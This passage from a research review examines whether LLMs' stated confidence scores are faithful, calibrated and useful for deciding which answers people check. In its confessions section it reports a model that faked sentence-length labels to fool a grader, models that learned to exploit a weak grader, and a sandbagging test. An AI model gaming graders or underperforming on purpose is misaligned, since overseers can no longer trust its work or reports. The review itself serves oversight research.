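| Instruction to report internal probabilities | 8.40 | .223 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised the scores and made them less faithful. Irrelevant remarks about a toaster raised the scores slightly more than criticism did, so tone probably isn't the whole cause. Any extra text before the question might have some effect, and praise seems to add to it. The test used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, apparently base models, so a current chatbot may respond differently.

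The instruction to report internal probabilities made no significant difference. Based on the published figures, it could have raised the correlation by about .03 at most, and it may well have lowered it. This is unsurprising because a model calculates the probabilities of an answer token at the very end of processing the text so far, and then passes on only the token it picked. When it later writes a score, it can use earlier stages of that processing, but it can't directly access the final probabilities.

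### An assessment formed just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests two ways the model might produce the score other than by copying those probabilities. The model might assess its answer only when it reaches the request for a score, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might make the assessment as soon as the answer is complete and retrieve it later.

In the main experiments, Google's Gemma 3 27B reads a trivia question, its own answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so any assessment it forms at the line break can't depend on the request. The researchers intervened in the model's internal activity in four ways:

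1. They steered the activity at the line break toward high or low confidence, and the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. Steering at the next token did nothing.
2. They replaced the internal representation of the answer with an average from other questions, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring only the original activity at the line break brought back part of the lost confidence.
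3. They copied the activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying it from another high-confidence question had much less effect.
4. They prevented some parts of the text from using information from others. When the position that produces the score couldn't use the question or the answer directly, about 10% of scores changed, no more than in a control test. When it couldn't use the line break, about 21% changed.

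In the fourth test, about 20% of the scores changed when the line break couldn't use information from the answer, and the effect occurred at an earlier stage of processing. So the model seems to assess the answer at the line break and retrieve that assessment when it writes the score.

This assessment contains more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The 75% given earlier for the same position comes from a different analysis in the paper.

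The information probably reaches the score by other routes too, since the interventions changed only some of the scores. Blocking the line break had an effect only after the researchers shortened the prompt. They think that with the original prompt, the information can reach the score through the hundred or more tokens in between. They found similar results in a smaller Qwen model and, for most of the tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

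If this account is right, the model forms its assessment whether or not anyone asks for it, and asking mostly causes the model to report it.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's rating of its answer could be about several things, such as whether the answer is true or whether the model will stand by it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* separates these with a second stage. The model answers and rates its answer before it is told about this stage, in which it decides whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

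The study measures how well the rating predicts whether the model will later show or withhold an answer, and how well it predicts whether the answer is right. On both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across eight models, the rating scored an average of 0.16 higher at predicting whether the model would show the answer than at predicting whether the answer was right. The answer's probability predicted both about equally well.

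That gap could arise because the model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold. The rating would then predict the decision very well, even if it were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct. To test this, the study subtracted the part of each rating that the answer's probability could predict. In four models that answer without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This suggests that the rating includes something related to whether the model commits to an answer but not to whether the answer is correct. However, the test assumes that the answer's probability captures nearly all the evidence of correctness in the rating.

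The model's internal activity showed the same pattern. Just after Gemma 4 31B answered, and before any mention of withholding the answer, its activity predicted its later decision about whether to withhold at 0.94, but predicted correctness at only about 0.66.

Such a score is a poor guide to the model's own uncertainty if we mean the probability of the answer, but it is considerably more faithful than Zhang's .135 suggests if we mean how likely the model is to stick to its answer. Most users who want to know how strong the evidence is would presumably be disappointed to get the second measure instead.

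### Do scores depend on the answer at all?

If a score reflects confidence in a particular answer, it should change when that answer is replaced with a different one. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this with two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question, inserted each answer, and calculated how likely the model was to give each possible score. When they compared these probabilities between pairs of answers, most pairs were almost the same, so the model would have stated much the same confidence whichever answer it had given.

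A second analysis estimated how much each part of the text contributed to the score through the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. The answer contributed less than the question. Seo and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer and that this is a main cause of overconfidence.

This seems to contradict *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, where the score depended on information from the answer. But that paper replaced the answer with an average over many questions, which left the model with nothing recognisable to assess, while Seo and colleagues replaced one plausible answer with another. The score could depend on whether there is a plausible answer without depending much on which one it is. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) supports this reading. It finds that a small group of components inside the models inflate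 the score, and that they respond to the answer largely regardless of whether it is correct.

The sampling may also make the scores look more independent of the answers than they are. A model that knows the answer to a trivia question will word it in several ways, and these should all get the same score. A fairer test would compare only answers with different meanings. The models also differ in size, and larger ones may assess their answers more carefully.

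*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miao and Ungar, offers another explanation for unfaithful scores. They argue that the model has the information it needs for a good score but fails to use it. They compared two patterns of activity in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicts how often the model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and the other predicts the score it states. In the model they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between the two patterns stayed below .04, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction.

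We would expect two patterns among thousands of dimensions to be unrelated by chance, so their low similarity alone is weak evidence, but a practical test supports it. When the researchers used the first pattern to steer the stated scores, the calibration error on maths problems fell from 15–36 points to 3–11. Researchers can clearly extract the information, but they found it by training a predictor on the model's right and wrong answers, so it may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the model's own uncertainty.

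Their results also conflict less with the Gemma experiments than they seem to. Miao and Ungar asked for the score before the answer and took their main measurements before the model had written anything, so it couldn't have retrieved an assessment of a finished answer. A model might use its information poorly when it predicts how well it will do, and better when it rates an answer it can see.

When the model had to both solve a problem and rate its confidence, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy patterns fell as low as −.63, compared with up to +.26 when it only rated. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to interference from the reasoning, but the timing also raises a doubt about that explanation. If they measured the activity before any reasoning, the instruction to do both tasks may be enough to cause the reversal.

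### Prompts that aim for a more faithful score

If Seo and colleagues are right, telling the model to consider its own answer before rating it should help. They tried this with three models on three sets of questions. They didn't measure faithfulness directly, but the instruction did little to help the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, separation improved in five of nine comparisons, by at most 3.5 points, and got slightly worse in the other four.

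Example scores in the prompt have a clearer effect. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, two identical examples made the model's scores less varied and less closely related to its internal confidence. Examples with very high scores pushed most of the model's scores to between 8 and 10. A user who writes "for instance, Confidence: 95%" may therefore get 95% back more often than the model's internal confidence warrants.

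No wording tested in these trials made scores reliably faithful. Asking for the rating in a separate message at least gives the model a finished answer to assess, and Zhang and colleagues suggest testing this. For a multiple-choice question or a short fact, users can get a rough measure of the model's internal confidence by asking the same question in several new chats and counting how many answers agree. This takes longer than asking for a score, but it doesn't depend on the model's rating of itself.

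### Training the score

Developers, unlike users, can train a model to give better scores. Seo and colleagues trained their models to give different scores to right and wrong answers to the same question. After this training, the scores' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones measured 58 to 77 on the same scale, compared with 50 to 60 when the models were instead told to consider the answer.

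In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained the small Gemma 3 4B to predict its own results over ten attempts. The target score was 5% if all ten attempts were wrong and 95% if all ten were right. This isn't quite training for faithfulness, because the target depends on whether the answers are correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its internal confidence is high, so a faithful score would be high too, but the target is 5%.

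The planned version failed because Cacioli trained it only on questions for which the model's most common answer was correct, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. An unplanned second version, trained on all 2,000 questions, learned to write either 5% or 95% beside nearly every answer. Of the answers it marked 95%, 77% were right, compared with 22% of those it marked 5%.

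Training the model to give a score also changed its answers. Accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, and by almost the same amount in the failed version, so the drop seems to come from the training in general rather than from the ability to give low scores. On a multiple-choice test, the second version's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but its answers also had a different format, and Cacioli treats the gain as needing replication.

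### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault can't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

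One task asked for a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, apparently to fool the grader. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, cheating on tests and ignoring instructions. The average chance that the model would break an instruction and then not confess was 4.4%. The share of its failures that it didn't confess also depends on how often it failed. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the tests, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

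According to OpenAI, most of the missed cases involved genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. This is a serious limitation for factual questions. When a model cheats, its own output contains evidence of the cheating. A model that has high confidence in a false birthday has no such evidence of its error, so its confession can faithfully reflect that confidence and still leave the error undetected.

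*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed to follow an instruction, rather than say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. The exception was a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, for instance to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

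Joglekar, Chen and colleagues say in the original paper that honesty "modestly improves with training", so the model was often honest before training. A user who asks an ordinary chatbot to list the instructions it didn't follow might therefore get a useful reply. But Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer such questions honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody asked about.

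Confessions aren't meant to improve the main answer. OpenAI states that "they do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it," and neither of its two posts reports better answers. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers became less accurate as the model learned to exploit the grader, but by the end of training its confessions reported nearly all of these failures.

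## Calibration: whether the stated score predicts being right

A faithful score shows how confident a model is in an answer, but models are very confident in some false answers. To decide which answers to rely on, a user needs a score that predicts whether an answer is right. Stated scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly in some recent tests, but did little better than chance in others.

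### Two ways to grade a score

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

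The sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of answers in a bin, and *N* is the total number of answers. Perfectly calibrated scores have an ECE of 0.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

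Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and writes 90% beside every answer. All ten answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 90% and the accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0.2. All 21 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one have tied scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. The scores are too high, and they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The table compares this with other scores the model could have given to the same ten answers.

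| Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 100% on seven answers (six right), 80% on three (one right) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 96% on the right answers, 92% on the wrong ones | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The last row has the worst calibration, but it is the only one that identifies all three mistakes.

ECE also depends on the bins. In the last row, both scores fall into the same bin if the bins are 10 points wide. If the bins are 5 points wide, they fall into different bins, and the ECE rises from 0.25 to 0.30 although the scores haven't changed. Dai and Wang (2026) warn in *Beyond 0–100* that this is a practical problem for language models. The models use so few different scores that most bins are nearly empty, and a small change to the boundaries can move a large share of the answers into different bins.

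### Evidence that asking works

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues made an early argument for asking a model to score its own answers. According to Kim and Kang's summary, these stated scores were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling the model's answers. In one method Tian and colleagues used, the model lists several guesses with a probability for each, and the most probable guess becomes its answer.

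Later comparisons gave mixed results. Kim and Kang found that stated scores can look better or worse than probabilities depending on the text that comes before the answer. The stated scores of their five small models had an average AUROC of .702. The probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of .568 when measured after the bare question, but .757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answers. On ECE, the probabilities did better in both cases, at about .31 compared with .433 for the stated scores.

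The best results for stated scores come from Meyer and colleagues. They had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 100 trivia questions and give a confidence score in the same reply, then dropped one question with a disputed answer. On the other 99, DeepSeek's scores had an AUROC of .956 and an ECE of .029, and Claude's had an AUROC of .937 and an ECE of .048.

The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so one more could change these figures considerably. If DeepSeek had made one more mistake and scored it above every right answer, its AUROC would have fallen from .956 to .86. The automatic grader also marked seven correct answers as wrong, one of them because it gave only a surname, and the researchers corrected these by hand. When a right answer with a high score is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident, so grading errors like these make models seem worse calibrated than they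 are.

Meyer and colleagues also asked each question three more times in new chats and counted how many replies matched the original answer. This count predicted correctness with an AUROC of only .765 for DeepSeek and .790 for Claude. It could take only four values, so many answers tied. All three extra replies also matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight. Asking again will therefore miss a misconception that the model repeats, though it may reveal a guess.

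Ibrahim and Zaki used social science labeling tasks, which are harder than trivia, and some models' stated scores still predicted well whether their answers were right. The table shows the median over 15 tasks for seven of their 19 models.

| Model | ECE | Share of items scored 90% or higher | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | .066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | .073 | 19% | 95% |
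| Claude Sonnet 5 | .075 | 10% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | .189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .333 | 86% | 64% |

The best-calibrated models rarely gave a score of 90% or more, and when they did, they were usually right. Luna scored most items that high and was wrong on about a third of them. All the models received the same added line asking for a score, so its wording can't explain the difference.

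### Calibration on a hard exam

Calibration looks much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions. Models are prompted to give a confidence score with each answer, and Scale Labs, which publishes the official leaderboard, uses these scores to calculate a calibration error. Unlike ECE, this error squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. If half the answers have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 40 points, the ECE is 20 points and this error is about 28.

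The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results from Scale AI as of 1 May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

Gemini's calibration error is about what it would have been if Gemini had stated 97% confidence in every answer. Some of the exam's questions are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, which exaggerates the errors, but probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

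Newer models are much more accurate on this exam. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Higher accuracy lowers the calibration error even if a model gets no better at judging its answers. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence has an error of 51 points when it is right 44% of the time, and 21 points when it is right 74% of the time.

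### Overconfidence and score collapse

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna on five kinds of questions and found that their stated scores were often much too high. Calibration improved when the models reasoned first, listed several guesses or rated each step of their reasoning. In the last method, the researchers multiplied the step scores, so five steps at 95% each give an overall confidence of 77%. Combining stated scores with agreement among repeated answers worked best in 13 of 20 comparisons, but no method worked well on questions requiring professional knowledge.

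Small models can be extremely overconfident. According to Cacioli, chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage. Gemma 3 4B did so for 97.7% of trivia answers, although it got only 57% of them right, and its AUROC was .554. A predictor that Cacioli trained on the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of .837, so that activity contained more information about which answers were right than the stated scores did.

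Larger models also show score collapse, in a milder form. Dai and Wang asked six of them to score their answers from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

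Collapsed scores can still be informative. The AUROC ranged from .74 to .88 across the six models, and the ECE from .08 to .17. In the ten-answer example, a model that used only two scores, 100% and 80%, had an AUROC of 0.76. A user of such a model can treat a score below its usual one as a warning, such as 85% from a model that nearly always writes 95%.

### Rating an answer that someone else supplies

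A model could give lower scores to hard questions without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Kim and Kang tested this by inserting answers for their five models to rate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave the correct answer only .056 more confidence than a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. The correct answer scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. If each tie counts as half a win, the correct answer wins 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

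The models' confidence scores depended partly on the answers. An answer borrowed from a different question received an average confidence of just .183. But on trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of the right answer with another changed the score by .114, twice as much as replacing a wrong answer with the right one did.

When a model answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer .044 more confidence than it gave another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the correct one. Kim and Kang didn't tell the models who had written each answer, so a model may have given its own answer more confidence because it found that answer more plausible.

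Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested authorship directly. They showed six open models multiple-choice questions along with one of the options as a proposed answer, and asked for the model's confidence in it. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation, and in the other it appeared in the user's turn. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own:

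| How the researchers measured confidence | Average increase for the model's "own" answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model would reply "true" | .158 |
| Percentage | .181 |
| Categories from "very low" to "very high" | .268 |

The effect varied a lot between models. With percentages, it was .354 for Qwen3 30B and only .015 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest using this to get better scores by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. In a chatbot, a user could paste the answer into a new chat and ask how likely it is to be right. In their experiment, this reduced the ECE for percentages by an average of .179. However, they had the models rate all four options for each question, only one of which was right, so the ideal average confidence was 25%. Almost anything that lowered the scores would have improved calibration. Presenting the answer this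 way makes the scores less inflated, but the ECE results don't show that it helps to find mistakes.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions are. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. A model that writes 92% beside every answer has an ECE of 0.01 on trivia if it gets 91% right, and 0.48 on an exam if it gets 44% right. A low ECE on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own answers. Meyer's AUROC figures are better evidence, because constant scores would have produced an AUROC of 0.5.

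The model also matters. Cacioli and Meyer both drew their questions from TriviaQA, but the AUROC was .554 for Gemma 3 4B and above .93 for the two much more capable models. However, a model that is better at the task isn't always better calibrated. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled most accurately overall but had nearly three times the calibration error of Claude Opus 5. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that developers may increasingly reward accurate self-assessment during training, which would explain the Claude results, but they have no direct evidence for this.

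Training can also make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions. When the models rated every option as a percentage, the average ECE was .39 for the base models and .61 for the chat versions.

Most tests compare scores for answers to different questions, so a model can get a good AUROC by giving high scores to easy questions and low scores to hard ones. Choosing between two plausible answers to the same question is harder. This may be why the models in Kim and Kang's study had an AUROC of .702 across questions but picked the right answer over a wrong one only 55% of the time. A low score can therefore be a useful sign that a question is hard for the model, even if the model can't tell whether its answer is correct.

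Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another. Ibrahim and Zaki studied a commercial labeling model that returns probabilities instead of writing a score. Its ECE was .063 on a task about Indian English dialect and .538 on a task about empathy. On the empathy task, it was at least 90% confident in 78% of its labels, but only 38% of those high-confidence labels were right.

Web search can change calibration too. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models 783 factual questions with and without search. Search made every model more accurate, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from .08–.14 to .17–.27. Kale attributes the rise to overconfidence, but that can't be the full explanation. With search, GPT-5 got 90.7% of the questions right, so even a score of 100% on every answer would give an ECE of only .09. Its reported ECE is .17. Either some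 scores were too low, or the calibration figures cover a different set of answers.

There is little evidence about long answers. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims with a score for each. True claims averaged .919 and false ones .830, with an AUROC of .884. But only five claims were clearly false, and one had a score of at least .90.

### Wording and scale

Equivalent requests for a score can produce different numbers. In Meyer's rewording test, the scores for 4% to 9% of answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. The test measured scores that the models gave in a separate message about a fixed answer, not the scores that came with the original answers. One of the two rewordings was a fairly large change because it asked how likely the answer was to be wrong.

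Neither rewording was reliably better. The plain paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from .920 to .944 but lowered Claude's from .959 to .927. Each model made so few mistakes that differences of this size could be due to chance.

Kale found that confidence scores were more stable across wordings. On 100 questions, Kale gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 two prompts, one asking them to rate their confidence and the other asking them to give a confidence score with their answer. The two sets of scores correlated at .84 to .88. This is compatible with Meyer's result, because one wording could lower every score by 10 points, and push many answers below a user's cut-off, without reducing the correlation. A cut-off that works with one prompt may therefore need adjusting for another.

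The rating scale also matters. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0–5 up to 0–100, measuring how much of the available information about correctness the scores captured, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The 0–20 scale did better than 0–100 for all seven models, with a small gain for GPT-5.2 (from .92 to .95) and a larger one for Llama 4 Maverick (from .82 to .89). The 0–5 scale did worst for every model. The models' accuracy on the questions was about the same on every scale.

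Part of the 0–20 scale's advantage may come from the way it was measured. Dai and Wang divided scores into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. On a 0–5 scale, only a 5 counts as high, while on a 0–100 scale the result depends heavily on whether the score a model gives most often is 90 or 95. A comparison using AUROC, which needs no cut-off, would show whether the 0–20 scale ranks answers better.

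Other changes to the scale did more harm than good. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' high scores crowded even closer to the top instead of spreading out, and GPT-5.2's result fell from .92 to .69. On an odd scale from 3 to 38, the models still tended to give multiples of five, and up to 21% of their scores fell well outside the permitted range. The models seem to rely more on familiar round numbers than on the scale itself.

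### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training might make scores reliable even if prompts can't. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and this probability was .04. After training, the correlation between their predictions and this probability was .73 on topics left out of the training data. The researchers read these predictions from a small component added to each model rather than from its written output, so part of the improvement could come from the change in method.

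On questions similar to the training questions, the models' predictions followed actual accuracy, but on less similar ones they followed the model's consistency, meaning how strongly its probabilities favoured one option, whether or not that option was right. For one model trained and tested on medical questions, predictions correlated .94 with consistency and .81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated its chances of being right on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

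On unfamiliar questions, this training made the scores more faithful than calibrated. Yax and colleagues argue that a model may have no way to detect an error it makes consistently, because a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Their experiment can't show whether the training would improve the answers, because the trained networks could no longer answer questions.

Training a model on its own results may also mainly teach it how high its scores should be on average. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained image-processing models to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of tasks. After training on a less accurate model's results instead of their own, two of the models underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 points. But even after training on their own results, the models correctly identified which of two kinds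 of task was harder for them in only 39% to 63% of cases, which is around chance.

Cacioli's training raised Gemma's AUROC from .554 to .774 on new trivia questions, though it also made the answers less accurate.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. To reward calibration, they can penalise each score by

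(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty is called the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Writing 70% costs an average of 0.21, while writing 95% costs 0.27 and writing 50% costs 0.25. The model does best by giving its true chance of being right.

This penalty doesn't reward accuracy, however. It is zero for a wrong answer scored 0%, just as it is for a right answer scored 100%. A developer who wants better answers as well as better scores has to reward right answers separately.

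Ibrahim and Zaki tested a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) whose developers had used a different calibration reward. The reward was the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the probability the model gave its chosen label. If the model is 70% sure, a right answer earns 0.3 and a wrong one loses 0.7. The gains and losses cancel out when it is right 70% of the time, so training stops pushing the probability up or down. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower than in the same model without this training (.128 versus .144), but the probabilities were still almost useless for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

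The trained model's labels improved, with the median F1 rising from .278 to .361. The comparison model had received no training for the task, so the gain may have come from practice at choosing labels rather than from the reward for calibration. To separate the two, the developers would need to train a second copy on the same examples and reward only correct answers.

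## Oversight: how stated scores affect what people check

Scores can reduce errors only if somebody uses them to choose what to check, and a misleading score might leave more errors in place than no score at all. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. People check an answer less if it comes with a high score.
2. Models often give high scores to wrong answers.
3. So asking for scores lets more errors pass unchecked.

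The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people might also check low-scored answers more. If most of the errors are in those answers, people would find more errors overall. The outcome depends on how well the scores rank answers by accuracy and on how much people would have checked without scores.

### Checking 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks only the answers scored below 0.8. Assume for now that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

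| Scores | Answers checked | Errors found | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| Collapsed | 50 | 15 | 185 |
| None, 300 checked at random | 300 | 60 | 140 |
| None, 50 checked at random | 50 | 10 | 190 |

When people use informative scores to choose which answers to check, they miss 90 fewer errors than if they checked the same number at random. With collapsed scores, they check only the 50 flagged answers and miss 45 more errors than if they checked 300 at random. They miss more only because they check fewer answers. The collapsed scores still identify errors slightly better than chance, since 30% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 20% overall.

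Most of the difference between collapsed and informative scores, however, comes from bad ranking. If the reviewer with collapsed scores also checked 250 of the high-scored answers, chosen at random, they would find about 49 more errors, and about 136 would still pass. Less checking therefore accounts for about 49 of the 135 additional errors that pass with collapsed scores, and bad ranking accounts for about 86.

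This split depends on which problem we fix first. A reviewer with informative scores who checked only 50 of the 300 flagged answers would find about 25 errors and miss 175. By this calculation, less checking explains 125 of the 135 additional missed errors, and bad ranking explains only 10. Extra checks catch many more errors when the ranking is good, so the two causes can't be fully separated.

A stated score can leave people worse off than no score would, mainly by replacing checks they would otherwise have made. It can do little harm to people who never check answers.

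### How much people check

Many people rarely check the sources that chatbots cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, a 2026 study, tracked how people used these sources. ChatGPT had the highest rates of any chatbot in the study, at about 22% for hovering over sources and 12% for clicking on them. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers and often agreed with them without looking at a source.

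In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, usually by looking for more information online or reading the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether hedged wording makes people check an AI's answers more. In all, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Three groups saw answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge.

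| Group | Same answer as the AI | Searched the internet (self-reported) | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 19.1% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 27.0% | 72.8% |
| "There is uncertainty, but…" | 77.6% | 23.2% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 92.9% | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge raised accuracy by about nine points, although it carried no information about which answers were wrong. It probably served as a general warning that the AI was unreliable. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the same random hedging might have led people to reject good answers. The impersonal hedge had no significant effect on accuracy, and the group without AI did at least as well as any other.

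In the first-person group, people reported searching for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, compared with 19% of answers in the group that never saw a hedge. So hedging seems to have led people to check the hedged answers more without checking the others less, which counts against the first premise. But the differences in searching between the groups that saw AI answers weren't statistically significant.

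In these self-reports, some participants probably also overstated how much they read. In the group without hedges, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about 75% of questions, but the estimated rate of logged clicks for a typical participant was under 3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because clicking varied a lot between people.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested numeric scores and logged what people did. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no scores, and the other three saw uncertainty displayed in different ways:

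- A single score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself, made no significant difference to clicks, searches or agreement with the AI. Accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 65.7% without a score. This difference could easily be chance, but with 48 people per group the experiment could also have missed a real loss of several points.
- A diagram that split the answer into a claim and its supporting or opposing arguments, each with a score, did reduce checking. People clicked links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Accuracy was about the same.
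- Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no significant change in checking or accuracy.

The single score is closest to what chatbot users ask for. The diagram reduced checking much more, but it also gave people arguments to read, and one participant skipped verification because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The arguments may therefore have reduced checking more than the numbers did.

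The evidence for the first premise is therefore mixed. Wording that expresses doubt can prompt people to check an answer, but these experiments don't show that a high score alone makes them check less than they would with no score.

### What people take confidence to mean

How people respond to a score also depends on what they think it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of an answer about a drug's side effects. The mock-ups gave the chatbot's confidence as a high or low label, as a percentage (85% or 30%), as a label with an expandable explanation, or in wording such as "reliable sources agree".

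All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But they interpreted confidence in several ways:

- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- how accurately the answer reflects the source
- a sign that the AI has already verified the answer

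Several people switched between meanings during the interview. The last meaning is the most dangerous for oversight. One participant said that if the AI was very confident, it had "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. Another wanted to use confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is the intended use of a score.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. It explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. One group saw no indicator. The others saw one of five:

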